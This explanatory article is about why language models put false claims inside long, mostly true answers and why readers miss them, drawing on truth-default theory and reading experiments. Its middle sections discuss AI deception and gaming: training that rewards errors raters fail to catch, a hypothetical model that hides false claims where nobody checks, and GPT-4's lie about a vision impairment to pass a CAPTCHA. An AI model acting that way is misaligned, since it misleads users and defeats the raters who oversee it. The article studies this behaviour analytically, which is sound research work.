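# False Claims Embedded in Long, Mostly True Answers from Language Models

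## What the pattern is and what could cause it

Large language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write new text, a word or part of a word at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. At least 46% of Americans say they use AI tools to look for information, according to an Ipsos figure that Shao cites in *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025). They often get back several paragraphs of confident, orderly prose. Most of the statements in it will be true, but some will be false, and researchers usually call the false ones hallucinations.

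An embedded false claim is a false statement in a text whose other statements are mostly true. It raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether models produce such text by accident, as a result of training, or by design. The second is whether surrounding true statements, length and polished writing make a false statement harder for people to catch. Readers can overlook an error that nobody hid on purpose, so showing that they miss errors does not show that a model hid them.

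Suppose someone asks how penicillin became a medicine and receives this (invented) answer:

> In 1928, at St Mary's Hospital in London, Alexander Fleming noticed that a *Penicillium* mould had stopped bacteria from growing around it. He published the finding the next year in the *British Journal of Experimental Pathology*. At Oxford, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain led the work that turned the substance into a drug, and Norman Heatley devised a way to extract it. In February 1941 the group treated a policeman, Albert Alexander, who improved until the supply ran out and then died. Fleming, Florey and Chain shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine in 1944.

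Everything in it is right except the last date. The three men shared the prize in 1945. The wrong year appears in the same kind of sentence as the right ones and is stated just as precisely, and a reader who recognised Fleming's mould in the first line may well have stopped checking by the fifth.

### Counting claims

A claim is a single statement that someone can check and find true or false. A sentence may contain several claims. The last sentence above contains at least four, one for each laureate and one for the year. The score depends on how finely a checker splits the text. The penicillin answer is 94% accurate when split into about sixteen claims, but 80% accurate when each sentence counts as one claim.

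An unsupported claim is one that the available sources do not back, whether it is true or false. For example, a checker who had only a short biography of Fleming might find nothing about Heatley and would then have to mark the claim about him unsupported, even though it is true.

Factual precision scores a whole answer by the share of its claims that the sources support. Padding an answer with true claims raises its score without removing any false ones. An answer with four claims, one of them false, has a factual precision of 75%. Adding thirty-six true claims raises it to 97.5%.

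Two error rates describe a set of answers. The claim-level error rate is the share of all claims that are false or unsupported. The response-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one such claim. The same model can score very well on one and poorly on the other.

### How rare errors reach most long answers

If each claim independently has the same probability *p* of being false, an answer with *n* claims is free of error with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The response-level error rate is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a claim-level error rate of 2%, about 55% of answers with forty claims would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55).

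| Claims in the answer | 0.5% of claims false | 2% of claims false | 5% of claims false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% of answers | 18% of answers | 40% of answers |
| 40 | 18% of answers | 55% of answers | 87% of answers |
| 100 | 39% of answers | 87% of answers | 99% of answers |

A developer would need to cut the error rate to about 0.13% of claims, or one in nearly 800, for only 5% of forty-claim answers to contain at least one false claim.

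In the 2% case, most flawed answers have a single error. About 36% of all the answers contain exactly one false claim, and 19% contain two or more. An answer with one false claim in forty is 97.5% accurate. Spot checks work well enough on a text with many errors, but they are unlikely to catch a single one. A reader who checks five of the forty claims at random has a 12.5% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check twenty to have an even chance.

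The independence assumption ignores clustering, and without knowing how errors cluster, nobcan work out from the claim-level error rate how many answers contain an error. If a hundred answers make forty claims each and 80 of the 4,000 claims are false, the claim-level error rate is 2%. If the errors fall independently, about 55 answers contain at least one. If they come in groups of four, each in a different answer, only 20 do. A model might produce such a group by confusing two people of the same name and getting the birthplace, employer, spouse and death date wrong together. A reader who checks five claims at random in one of those 20 answers has a 43% chance of finding an error. At the extremes, two answers could be entirely false or 80 answers could contain one false claim each, so the response-level error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 80%.

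The other doubtful assumption is that every claim is equally likely to be false. A long answer is much easier to check if its errors are concentrated in one known kind of claim. Suppose thirty-six of the forty claims are common knowledge and never wrong, and the other four are references, each with a 20% chance of being false. The average error rate is still 2%, and 59% of answers contain an error, but a reader who knows this can catch every error by checking only the four references.

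### Three explanations

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) shows with an example why the text alone will rarely show where a false claim came from. A model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have had no accurate information and produced a plausible completion. It may have had mixed or negative evidence and agreed with the user anyway, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have had an objective that the user's false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. The sentence is identical in all three cases. For false claims inside long answers, the corresponding explanations are by-product, selection and strategy, respectively.

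The by-product explanation attributes the pattern entirely to scattered errors made at a low rate, which leave an occasional false claim in mostly true answers. Shao describes hallucinations as the output of systems that predict likely words without beliefs, communicative goals or any intent to deceive. In February 2025, for example, Google's AI Overview repeated as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers, though nobody at Google meant to mislead anyone.

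If the by-product explanation is right, false claims should be most common where the training text is thin or contradictory, such as for exact dates, minor figures, page numbers and references. Some evidence points that way. Shao mentions a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references when the questions concerned science with a broad, settled consensus, while Shi and colleagues cite fabrication rates from 6% to over 90% in other work. Different models and prompts must account for part of that range. The explanation also implies that the text around a false date should read like the text around a true date, no smoother and no more detailed.

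Selection during training could cause the pattern. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a model to produce answers that human raters, or a model of their judgments, score highly. An error lowers an answer's score only if the rater notices it. Over many rounds, training could therefore favour answers whose errors raters miss, even if nothing in the model represents a goal of avoiding notice.

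This effect has a mild version and a worrying one. In the mild version, training removes more of the obvious errors than the subtle ones. Suppose a model makes ten errors per hundred answers, five obvious and five subtle, and training removes four of the obvious ones and one of the subtle ones. The model now makes half as many errors, but the subtle share has risen from 50% to 80%, so readers would catch a smaller fraction of those that remain. In the worrying version, training makes wrong answers more convincing, while the number of errors stays the same or rises. Under both versions, we would expect false claims where checking takes raters the most effort. The whole answer might also become more polished and confident, since raters may reward those qualities too. Neither version gives a reason to expect anything special about the sentences next to a false claim. The natural test compares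 one model before and after training. It has to count errors as well as measure the share that people catch, because a fall in the detection rate alone would also fit the mild version.

Of the three explanations, strategy requires the strongest assumptions and the most evidence. Under this explanation, the model represents the claim as false, meaning that its internal activity distinguishes the claim from true ones, and arranges the text so that the reader will not notice. Shi and colleagues require evidence of three things to call a deception strategic: an objective that the system pursues, a representation that misleading the recipient would advance it, and selection of the output on that basis. They count several documented cases, including one in which GPT-4 falsely claimed a vision impairment to get a person's help with a CAPTCHA. GPT-4 told that lie to complete a task, which makes the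 case quite different from a wrong date in a history lesson.

If a model places false claims strategically, they should appear where the reader's mistake serves the model's objective, even on subjects the model otherwise gets right. The true claims around them should differ from those around comparable true statements, perhaps by being more detailed or easier to verify. The placement should also change with incentives, so a strategic model told that someone will check its references but not its dates would move its false claims into the dates. A simple drop in errors would be much weaker evidence of strategy, since a prompt that mentions checking may make any model write more cautiously.

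Finding the right answer inside a model that gave the wrong one would not show that the model was being strategic. Shi and colleagues point out that models may encode correct answers internally even when their false outputs are side effects of training. A strategic model should also encode what the reader believes and what there is to gain from misleading them. Shi and colleagues place side effects and strategy on a continuum, where one false statement can come partly from each. They define deception broadly, as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. By that definition a side effect of training can count as deception, so the word "deception" in a paper's title doesn't establish that a model misled readers strategically.

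Researchers have also done the least to measure how true material is arranged. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. All 50 test for fabrication, which means producing false content, and nine test for omission. Three touch on what Shi and colleagues call pragmatic distortion, in which technically true statements mislead through framing or emphasis, but none focuses mainly on it.

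The developers' published rules make roughly the same distinction. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the honesty principle as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and adds that the company retired much of its detailed style guidance, where advice on padding usually appears. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and judges them similar in philosophy and practice. The earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), prohibited intentionally untrue statements by default, along with deliberately withholding information in ways that would materially change the user's understanding, which covers much misleading framing. It also said that every factual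 claim should be correct and that models should leave out inessential details they were unsure of. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a new constitution for its models in January 2026; its announcement places honesty under being "broadly ethical" and leaves the detail to the constitution. Strategy would break both companies' rules, unless someone had explicitly instructed the model to deceive, which OpenAI's default allows for. By-product errors fall short of OpenAI's 2025 accuracy standard but are not lies. Selection is harder to classify, because it breaks no rule against lying, yet the training rewards errors that the accuracy standard is meant to prevent. Both companies concede that their models may not live up to these documents, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target.

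### An experiment on readers

None of this shows that a false claim is harder to notice when the statements around it are true. Shao says hallucinations could seem credible because they are fluent, coherent and authoritative in tone, but calls this speculative and says it needs empirical testing. Truth-default theory holds that people believe what they are told unless something makes them suspicious. This gives a reason to expect an effect, but no estimate of its size.

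Researchers could measure the effect of surrounding true claims by randomly assigning readers to three groups. All three would see the same false claim in the same words, but the first group would see it alone, the second among four true claims, and the third among thirty-nine. The false claim's position in the text would vary. Readers would mark whatever they think is wrong, without being told how many errors to expect. If the detection rate falls as the number of true claims rises, the surrounding claims make the false one harder to notice.

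Each group also needs a comparison group that sees a true version of the same claim, because readers of a long text may be less likely to mark any claim, true or false. Suppose 60% of readers mark the false claim when it stands alone and 30% mark it when it appears among thirty-nine others. If 40% and 10% of readers in the respective comparison groups mark the true version, the gap is 20 points in both cases. By that measure, readers of the long text are no worse at telling false from true, so the drop from 60% to 30% would not show that the other claims concealed the false one.

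The effect of length also needs to be separated from the effect of the other claims being true. Reading thirty-nine extra claims takes time and attention whether or not they are true, so another group should read a text of the same length in which several of the other claims are obviously false. If this group misses the original false claim as often as readers of the mostly true text do, the cause is the amount of material they have to read. If this group catches it more often, the true claims around it were making it more believable. Repeating the test with the same texts in clumsy prose would show whether polished writing also affects detection.

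If accurate surroundings make ordinary readers less likely to detect a false claim, they probably have the same effect on raters, and selection based on ratings could then favor the pattern. If they don't, selection would have to depend on some other weakness in the grading, such as raters who lack the time or expertise to check.

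## Theories of why people believe by default

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, traces truth-default theory to a graduate school experiment in which he and Steven McCornack warned participants that a speaker might lie to them. The warning made people less trusting, but they still leaned towards judging messages honest. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recalls first blaming this on flawed or lazy thinking. He later decided that believing people is usually a sound policy, and he chose the word "default" partly because "bias" sounds like a fault.

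### From belief to suspicion and back

The theory starts with a default state in which the listener takes in what the speaker says without considering that it might be false. This state differs from truth bias, which researchers measure by asking people to judge a set of messages and counting the share they call honest. A person can therefore show truth bias even while thinking hard about whether the messages are lies.

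Asking participants whether someone is lying makes them consider the possibility, so experiments probably overstate how often people catch lies in ordinary life. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, estimates that unprompted detection is close to zero. His favourite example is the research assistant who poses as a fellow participant, whom real participants almost never suspect.

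A trigger is anything that ends the default state of belief, such as an obvious motive to lie, shifty behaviour, an inconsistent story, a conflict with something the listener already knows, or a warning from someone else. According to *The Brunswik Lens Model*, an article on deception and autism, a strong enough trigger makes the listener suspicious, and they start to scrutinise the message. If the evidence then crosses a second threshold, the listener concludes that the speaker is lying. Otherwise, they go back to believing. Someone who half remembers that Fleming won the Nobel Prize in 1945 might pause at "1944", notice nothing else odd and read on.

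A high-quality account can also weaken the effect of a trigger. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* describes an experiment with three statements about sexual harassment. CBCA, or criteria-based content analysis, scores testimony on features such as rich detail and unexpected complications. Most participants with no background information judged all three statements true. Hearing that the speaker had a motive to lie made participants more doubtful, except when the statement was of high quality.

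Levine argues that believing by default serves people well because most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. Checking everything would also bring conversation to a halt. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), he calls it "an unthinkable burden". The drawback is that people occasionally believe a lie, though they usually find out later from evidence or a confession. Levine limits the argument to settings where honesty is the norm and a mistake does little harm, so it would cover a wrong date in a history answer but not a wrong drug dose.

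### Why a reader who catches nothing can score 97.5%

Because people lean towards belief, they judge truths more accurately than lies. Levine calls this the veracity effect. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis of many lie-detection experiments found that people correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Researchers usually quote the average of the two, 54%, as human accuracy, but that figure applies only when half the messages are lies.

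Hee Sun Park and Levine turned this into a formula for any mixture, which Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, gives in words:

> overall accuracy = (share true × accuracy on truths) + (share false × accuracy on lies)

A reader who believes everything in a text with 39 true claims and one false one judges (39/40 × 100%) + (1/40 × 0%) = 97.5% of the claims correctly. The table compares that reader with the average participant in Bond and DePaulo's data and with a hypothetical careful reader.

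| Reader | Correct on true claims | Correct on false claims | Score with 20 true, 20 false | Score with 39 true, 1 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 97.5% |
| Average participant | 61% | 47% | 54% | 61% |
| Careful reader | 90% | 60% | 75% | 89% |

In an answer with 39 true claims and one false one, a reader who accepts every claim is 97.5% accurate. A careful reader with a 60% chance of catching the false claim is less accurate overall if they also doubt an average of 3.9 true claims. To beat 97.5%, a reader's detection rate has to be more than 39 times their false-alarm rate, so a reader who detects 60% of false claims has to doubt fewer than about 1.5% of true ones. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well readers find embedded errors, and experiments have to report the two rates separately.

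On these figures, the careful reader's effort is worthwhile only if missing the error does more than 6.5 times as much harm as doubting a true claim (3.9 ÷ 0.6).

General suspicion has the same drawback. Levine reports that it makes people more accurate on lies and less accurate on truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel out in experiments. If suspicion raised accuracy on lies by ten points and lowered accuracy on truths by ten points, overall accuracy would stay the same in an even mixture but fall by 9.5 points in the text with one false claim.

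The model is also relevant to whether surrounding truths make a false claim harder to detect. It predicts that overall accuracy rises in a straight line as the share of honest messages increases, as it would if people's accuracy on lies didn't depend on how many truths surrounded them. Levine and colleagues tested this prediction in 2006 and confirmed it. The result is only weak evidence that surrounding truths don't hide lies, because these experiments used separate messages. The first four sentences of an essay may make a false date in the fifth more believable, even though one stranger's honesty doesn't do the same for another stranger's lie.

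### Does understanding a statement mean believing it?

Levine drew partly on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who made the stronger claim that understanding any statement includes accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Spinoza had held this view, while Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it. Gilbert saw a way to test which was right. If rejection is an extra step that takes effort, then interrupting people should leave them believing false statements, but should not make them disbelieve true ones.

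In 1990, Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone showed participants definitions of unfamiliar words, such as "a monishna is a star", and told them after each one whether it was true or false. On some trials, participants also had to press a button when they heard a tone. These interruptions made them more likely to remember false definitions as true, but not true ones as false.

A second experiment, published by Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone in 1993, is closer to the case of a false claim embedded in true text. Participants read crime reports that mixed true statements in black with false ones in red, and then recommended a prison term. Some had to watch for a particular digit as they read. These distracted readers recommended terms nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime sound worse as when they made it sound milder. The false statements had little effect on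 readers who could concentrate.

Gilbert's experimenters, though, told participants which statements were false, and distraction kept them from using that information. A chatbot's answer doesn't label its false claims, so a reader who doesn't know when Fleming won the prize has no basis for rejecting the wrong date, 1944, even without distraction.

Later experiments also weakened the general claim. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov pointed out in 2005 that learning one of Gilbert's statements was false told people little. Someone who learns that a monishna is not a star still doesn't know what it is. When they used statements whose falsity was informative, distraction no longer biased people towards belief. In 2009, Tobias Richter and colleagues found that distracted readers still rejected false statements when they had the relevant knowledge, such as that soft soap is not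 edible. Gilbert's method may also have forced people to guess. When other experimenters let distracted participants answer that they were unsure, the bias towards belief disappeared.

So people probably don't believe everything they understand, even briefly. Truth-default theory can still hold, because it requires only that people rarely start to doubt unprompted. The findings suggest that errors on familiar subjects should be easier to catch, although in the Moses illusion people overlook a wrong detail about a story they know well.

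A rival explanation, the adaptive lie detector account, doesn't assume a default. On this view, people look for clues in the message itself and, when those are weak, rely on what they know about the situation. They usually believe others because others are usually honest. The account also explains why people who expect deception, or who have been trained to spot it, sometimes lean towards disbelief.

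### How people mix truth and lies

In most lie-detection experiments of the 1980s, researchers told participants either to lie or to tell the truth. McCornack instead described situations that had tempted other students to lie and asked people what they would say. He expected to sort their replies into true and false, but most were partly true and partly false.

McCornack's information manipulation theory, published in 1992, builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that a speaker is giving them enough information and that it is true, relevant and clear. A speaker can mislead them by secretly violating any of these assumptions. If someone asks how Albert Alexander did on penicillin, "he improved at once" is true but leaves out that he later died. McCornack thinks omission is the most common form of deception, and nearly impossible to detect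 for anyone who doesn't already know what is missing.

In a 2014 revision of the theory, McCornack and colleagues argued that people build speech piece by piece and slip small falsehoods into otherwise truthful talk, sometimes without planning beforehand to deceive. Scott Jacobs and colleagues had objected in 1996 that the first version neglected the false conclusions speakers lead listeners to draw, and McCornack himself has said that the first version described deception more than it explained it.

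Research on liars supports the basic picture. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, cite two studies by Drew Leins and colleagues in which 67% and 86% of liars based their stories partly on real experiences. Loconte and Kleinberg call the false parts of such stories embedded lies. To collect examples, they asked 1,042 participants to write two accounts of an event from their own lives, such as a car accident or a job interview. One account was true, and the other described the same event with false details that would bring some advantage, such as a bigger insurance payout. To encourage convincing lies, the researchers told participants that they might win £50 if an expert found the false account credible, though everyone was entered in the draw. Participants then marked their own lies.

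The deceptive accounts contained five lies on average, which made up about a third of the words. Participants based nearly half of these lies on their own experience and invented about a third outright. The instructions asked everyone to keep the event and change the details, so the share of words that were lies is weak evidence of how much people lie without instructions.

Loconte and Kleinberg then trained several programs to tell the two kinds of account apart. Guessing would have scored 50%. The best program, a version of the language model Llama 3, scored 64%. They also tried a model that had scored 79% in earlier work on fabricated statements. It managed 56%, and nearly all of the drop came from the deceptive accounts:

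| Test of the earlier model | Truthful accounts recognised | Deceptive accounts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, with fabricated statements | 81% | 78% |
| Loconte and Kleinberg, with embedded lies | 76% | 35% |

Loconte and Kleinberg conclude that embedded lies are harder to detect than fabrications. They reason that a model that had only learned the quirks of its training data would also have done worse on the truthful accounts. This is plausible but not conclusive, since a model might classify most unfamiliar texts as truthful. Better evidence from their data is that the deceptive accounts Llama 3 detected contained slightly more lies on average than those it missed (5.3 versus 4.4), as expected.

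The experiment had no human judges, and the programs only had to detect whether an account contained lies, not locate them. With a third of the words false, the task was also much easier than finding one bad claim in forty. Loconte and Kleinberg also cite an experiment by Brianna Verigin and colleagues in which lies inside truthful accounts did not differ in quality from lies inside fabricated ones. This counts against the idea that surrounding truths do anything special to disguise a lie. A mostly true text may be hard to tell from a wholly true one simply because less of it is false.

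### Applying the theories to chatbots

Truth-default theory describes what happens in the listener, so it might apply whether or not the source has motives. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to politicians' false statements, which are not lies if the politician believes them. It treats a published fact-check as a trigger for doubting what people would otherwise have accepted.

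A chatbot's answer also gives readers few triggers for suspicion. They see no nervous face and usually no motive, and the prose is coherent. The remaining triggers are a conflict with something the reader knows or a warning from another source. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises interviewers to ignore a confident manner and abundant detail, and to check statements against what they know of the context. This advice suits chatbots even better, because some human liars reveal themselves through their manner, but if a model writes its true and false sentences in the same assured style, the style can't help readers tell them apart.

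There are also good reasons to doubt that the theory applies to language models. Levine states it for communication between humans and bases the default on their need to cooperate. Readers may not trust software in the same way. They may also trust it more than a person, as they trust a calculator, for reasons unrelated to honesty. And many users have heard that chatbots make things up, which gives them a standing reason for suspicion that people rarely have about a colleague.

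On Levine's theory, readers warned about false claims should lose their suspicion and return to believing if nothing in the answer sustains it. On the adaptive account, how much they believe should depend on the error rate they expect from chatbots. Researchers could test the two accounts by telling some readers that 2% of a chatbot's claims are false and others that 20% are, then seeing whether the difference in doubt lasts to the end of a long answer.

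The theories about speakers apply less well to language models. People in Loconte and Kleinberg's experiment lied where lying would benefit them, for instance about the damage from a crash. A model's accidental error about a date serves no such purpose, so McCornack's theory would fit only a model that misled people strategically.

None of this work measured how readily people believe machine-written text. There is more evidence on how language models judge what people write. David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock found in 2024 that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard called almost every statement honest, even when the prompt encouraged suspicion. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that newer models also tend to judge statements honest. Both small and large models showed this tendency with simple prompts, and the two largest, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, showed it with every prompt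 tried.

Instructions can easily change how often a model judges statements to be honest, however. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models judge 700 statements, half of them deceptive, under instructions based on seven theories of deception. Overall, the models called 58% of the statements honest and were right 54.6% of the time. These figures imply that they recognised about 63% of the truths and caught about 46% of the lies, very close to Bond and DePaulo's results for people. The models called 88% of the statements honest under instructions based on truth-default theory, but only 32% under instructions based on the verifiability approach, which predicts that liars avoid details someone could check. Accuracy stayed between 51% and 59% under all seven theories. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories changed which answer the models favoured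 when they had nothing to go on, but did not help them tell truth from lies.

A tendency to believe would matter if developers used such models to grade answers during training, because a lenient grader accepts more false claims. But the models in these experiments judged whether a person was lying, often about something outsiders couldn't check, such as the person's opinion of a friend or a stay at a hotel, whereas a model grading the penicillin answer can look up the year of the prize.

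## Experiments on errors in human-written text

Readers can miss an error even when they know the right answer. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, one of several effects that researchers have found by giving people text with errors and counting how many notice. In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the errors, so the results are evidence about readers and not about language models.

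### The Moses illusion

Erickson and Mattson told participants beforehand that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants still gave the expected answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions. In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson moved the wrong name to the front of a statement, "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether it was true. Participants missed 26.5% of the errors. Putting the name in focus probably helped, but the switch from answering questions to judging statements could account for some of the drop.

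The wrong name also has to resemble the right one. People were more likely to overlook names closer in meaning to Noah, and the illusion disappeared when the wrong name was Nixon. Later experimenters found that a similar sound also strengthens the illusion.

One explanation is partial matching, in which readers compare only some of the words with what they remember and accept the whole if enough of them fit. "Animals", "each kind" and "Ark" all fit the story of Noah, so readers miss the wrong name. Lynne Reder and Axel Cleeremans argued for this account, and experiments support it by showing that the illusion is stronger when more words in a question match the true version. This finding comes closer than most of the research to showing that surrounding true text makes an error harder to notice. But the matching words were all in the same sentence and concerned the same fact. A true sentence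 about Fleming's mould does not make "1944" a better match for "1945", so the finding may not apply to separate claims in a long answer.

Reder and Gail Kusbit found evidence against the idea that people notice the wrong name and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. They asked some participants to answer literally and others to ignore small slips. If people notice the slip and then overlook it, ignoring slips should take extra work. But the participants told to ignore slips made fewer errors and answered faster.

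Speckmann and Unkelbach tested the politeness explanation in a different way, with multiple-choice questions that always offered "can't say" as an answer. Each participant got 40 questions, half of them distorted. Despite the constant reminder that a question might be faulty, students in the first experiment gave the expected answer to 49% of the distorted questions, and American participants online in the second gave it to 53%. The second group also took a test of the facts afterwards. Leaving out the questions whose key fact a participant didn't know barely changed the result, so ignorance explains very little of the illusion.

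The last two experiments, with 613 students in all, tested whether people would do better if they had a reason to try. Some students won 15 or 30 cents for each right answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one. They could skip a question by choosing "don't know", which cost nothing. These are the combined results:

| Stake per question | Distorted questions answered as if sound | Distorted questions marked unanswerable | Sound questions marked unanswerable |
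|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| 15 cents | 41% | 45% | 11% |
| 30 cents | 39% | 46% | 11% |

The stakes made students somewhat less likely to fall for the distorted questions, mostly because they skipped more questions. They were hardly any better at identifying the distorted ones. The drop in wrong answers was statistically reliable in the first experiment and in the two combined, but not in the second alone. Speckmann and Unkelbach calculate that they paid about €4 for each wrong answer avoided, and they conclude that laziness plays a small part in the illusion. If so, telling people to read a chatbot's answer more carefully may not help much, at least with errors that closely resemble the truth.

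These figures show that a reader can miss one plausible wrong detail despite having the knowledge to reject it. The questions came one at a time and every second one was faulty, so the figures don't measure how often readers miss such a detail in a page of otherwise correct prose.

### Errors in the background of a sentence

Serge Brédart and Karin Modolo tested the effect of focus without the change of task that complicated Erickson and Mattson's second experiment. They asked people to verify sentences like "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" and "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark". In *The "exaptation" of linguistic implicit strategies*, Lombardi Vallauri (2016) reports that people noticed the error in the first sentence but tended to miss it in the second, where the grammar directs attention to the animals.

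A related way to put information in the background is to presuppose it, which means writing as if the reader already knows and accepts it. The question about how many animals Moses took on the ark presupposes that he took some. Lombardi Vallauri describes an experiment by Langford and Holmes in which people took longer to detect false information in a presupposition than in an assertion. In another, Elizabeth Loftus showed people a short film of a car accident and then asked questions that presupposed things the film hadn't shown. Most of the viewers gave wrong answers that fitted the false presuppositions.

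Lombardi Vallauri argues that presupposition originally saves effort, since nobody needs to examine what they already know, and that advertisers exploit people's habit of not examining presupposed information. "Let Philips open your eyes" presupposes that the customer's eyes are closed, a claim that would sound insulting if the company asserted it. The laboratory results support his claim about attention better than his claim about advertising, for which he gives examples but doesn't measure how customers respond.

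A false date could therefore be easier or harder to catch depending on whether the sentence asserts it or presupposes it. The penicillin answer asserted that three men shared the prize in 1944. It could have said instead, "When the three men shared the prize in 1944, Albert Alexander had been dead for three years." A reader of that sentence is more likely to think about Alexander than about the date. To look for signs that a model hides its false claims, researchers could check whether it presupposes them more often than true claims of the same kind. The claims have to be of the same kind because honest writers also presuppose dates and minor details.

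### False facts in stories

Stories are closer to chatbot answers because the reader meets the error in continuous prose. Lisa Fazio and colleagues first asked people simple questions such as "What is the largest ocean in the world?" Two weeks later, the same people read stories containing some plausible errors about such facts, then answered the questions again. *More than true or false* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026) reports that participants accepted false information from the stories as true even when they had known the right answer two weeks earlier.

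This result is more worrying than the Moses illusion. Someone who answers "two" has overlooked a wrong name but presumably still believes that Noah built the ark, whereas Fazio's readers later gave the wrong fact as an answer. However, the experiment measured people's later answers rather than whether they noticed the errors. A reader may notice an error and still repeat it later, having forgotten where it came from. The effect could also be larger or smaller for chatbots, because people may read fiction less critically than an answer to their own question, or trust it less as a source of facts.

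Hinze and colleagues found that readers rely much more on false information they judge plausible than on false information they judge implausible. Nadia Brashier and Elizabeth Marsh have suggested that people judge truth intuitively by how often information is true in general, how easy it feels to process, and whether it fits what they remember. An embedded false claim could seem true by all three measures, since most of the claims around it are true, the prose is easy to read, and the claim is often close to the truth.

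Readers check what they read to some extent without being asked. In a task devised by Tobias Richter and colleagues, people read a statement one word at a time and then say whether the last word is spelled correctly. They take longer to say "yes" when the statement is false, although its truth has nothing to do with the spelling. Abendroth and Richter used the task with claims about public controversies such as biofuels. False claims that went against people's beliefs slowed them down, but people responded to false claims that agreed with their beliefs about as quickly as to true ones. When participants judged the claims directly in a separate task, they also made more mistakes on false claims that agreed with their beliefs.

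This automatic check could catch some embedded errors, but only where the reader has a belief for the claim to conflict with.

### Careful reading and skimming

People who ask a chatbot a question often want only the gist of a long answer. In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, Soltan, Warrington and colleagues (2025) tracked medical students' eye movements to study how skimming changes reading. In their first experiment, students went through short case descriptions at about 202 words a minute when reading carefully and 471 when skimming. At those speeds, a 500-word answer takes about two and a half minutes to read and one minute to skim.

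Their third experiment tested accuracy. Twenty students read 56 single sentences about medicine, some accurate ("Type 2 diabetes can cause retinopathy, neuropathy and nephropathy") and some inaccurate, such as one claiming that diabetes can cause "panda eyes", a pattern of bruising around the eyes. Students read carefully in one half of the experiment and skimmed in the other. Accuracy made no reliable difference to how long they spent on their first pass through a sentence. It did affect how long they spent going back over it:

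| | Accurate sentence | Inaccurate sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading time, careful reading | 1,702 ms | 2,112 ms | 410 ms |
| Rereading time, skimming | 452 ms | 526 ms | 74 ms (not statistically reliable) |

Soltan and colleagues conclude that skimmers connect what they read with their medical knowledge only superficially. That seems likely, but the two differences in the table make the evidence look stronger than it is. Skimmers reread far less of everything, which left less time for a difference to appear. Inaccurate sentences increased rereading time by 24% in careful reading and 16% in skimming. With only 20 students, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase of 16%, and Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that a larger experiment might find small effects in skimming.

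The researchers also didn't ask the students to mark errors. Longer rereading suggests that something seemed wrong to a student, but the student might not have been able to say what. The experiment makes it plausible that people who skim a long answer miss one chance to catch a false claim, because they don't go back to a sentence that didn't make sense. To measure this effect, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with whole passages and ask readers to mark the errors.

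### Ease of reading and repetition

Polished prose might make a false claim more believable because it is easy to read. The usual explanation, as given in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, starts from the fact that people are more aware of a feeling than of its cause. The paper lists several things that make a claim feel easier to process, and so more likely to be true: a coherent argument, an earlier encounter with the claim, or a colour contrast that makes the words easier to see. Of these, only a coherent argument has anything to do with whether the claim is right.

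Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz found the reverse effect with the Moses illusion. People spotted the wrong name more often when the question was in a hard-to-read font. *Is less readable liked better?*, a paper on fonts and poetry, describes this result but notes that related experiments have found the opposite. Even if the effect is real, fonts and colours affect how easily people see the words. A well-organised paragraph is easy to read for other reasons, and its organisation may also help a reader notice that two of its claims conflict.

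Researchers have studied repetition much more thoroughly. In an early experiment by Lynn Hasher and colleagues, participants judged the validity of true statements and false ones, such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". They returned two and four weeks later to judge more statements, some new and some repeated. According to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, they rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether the statements were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

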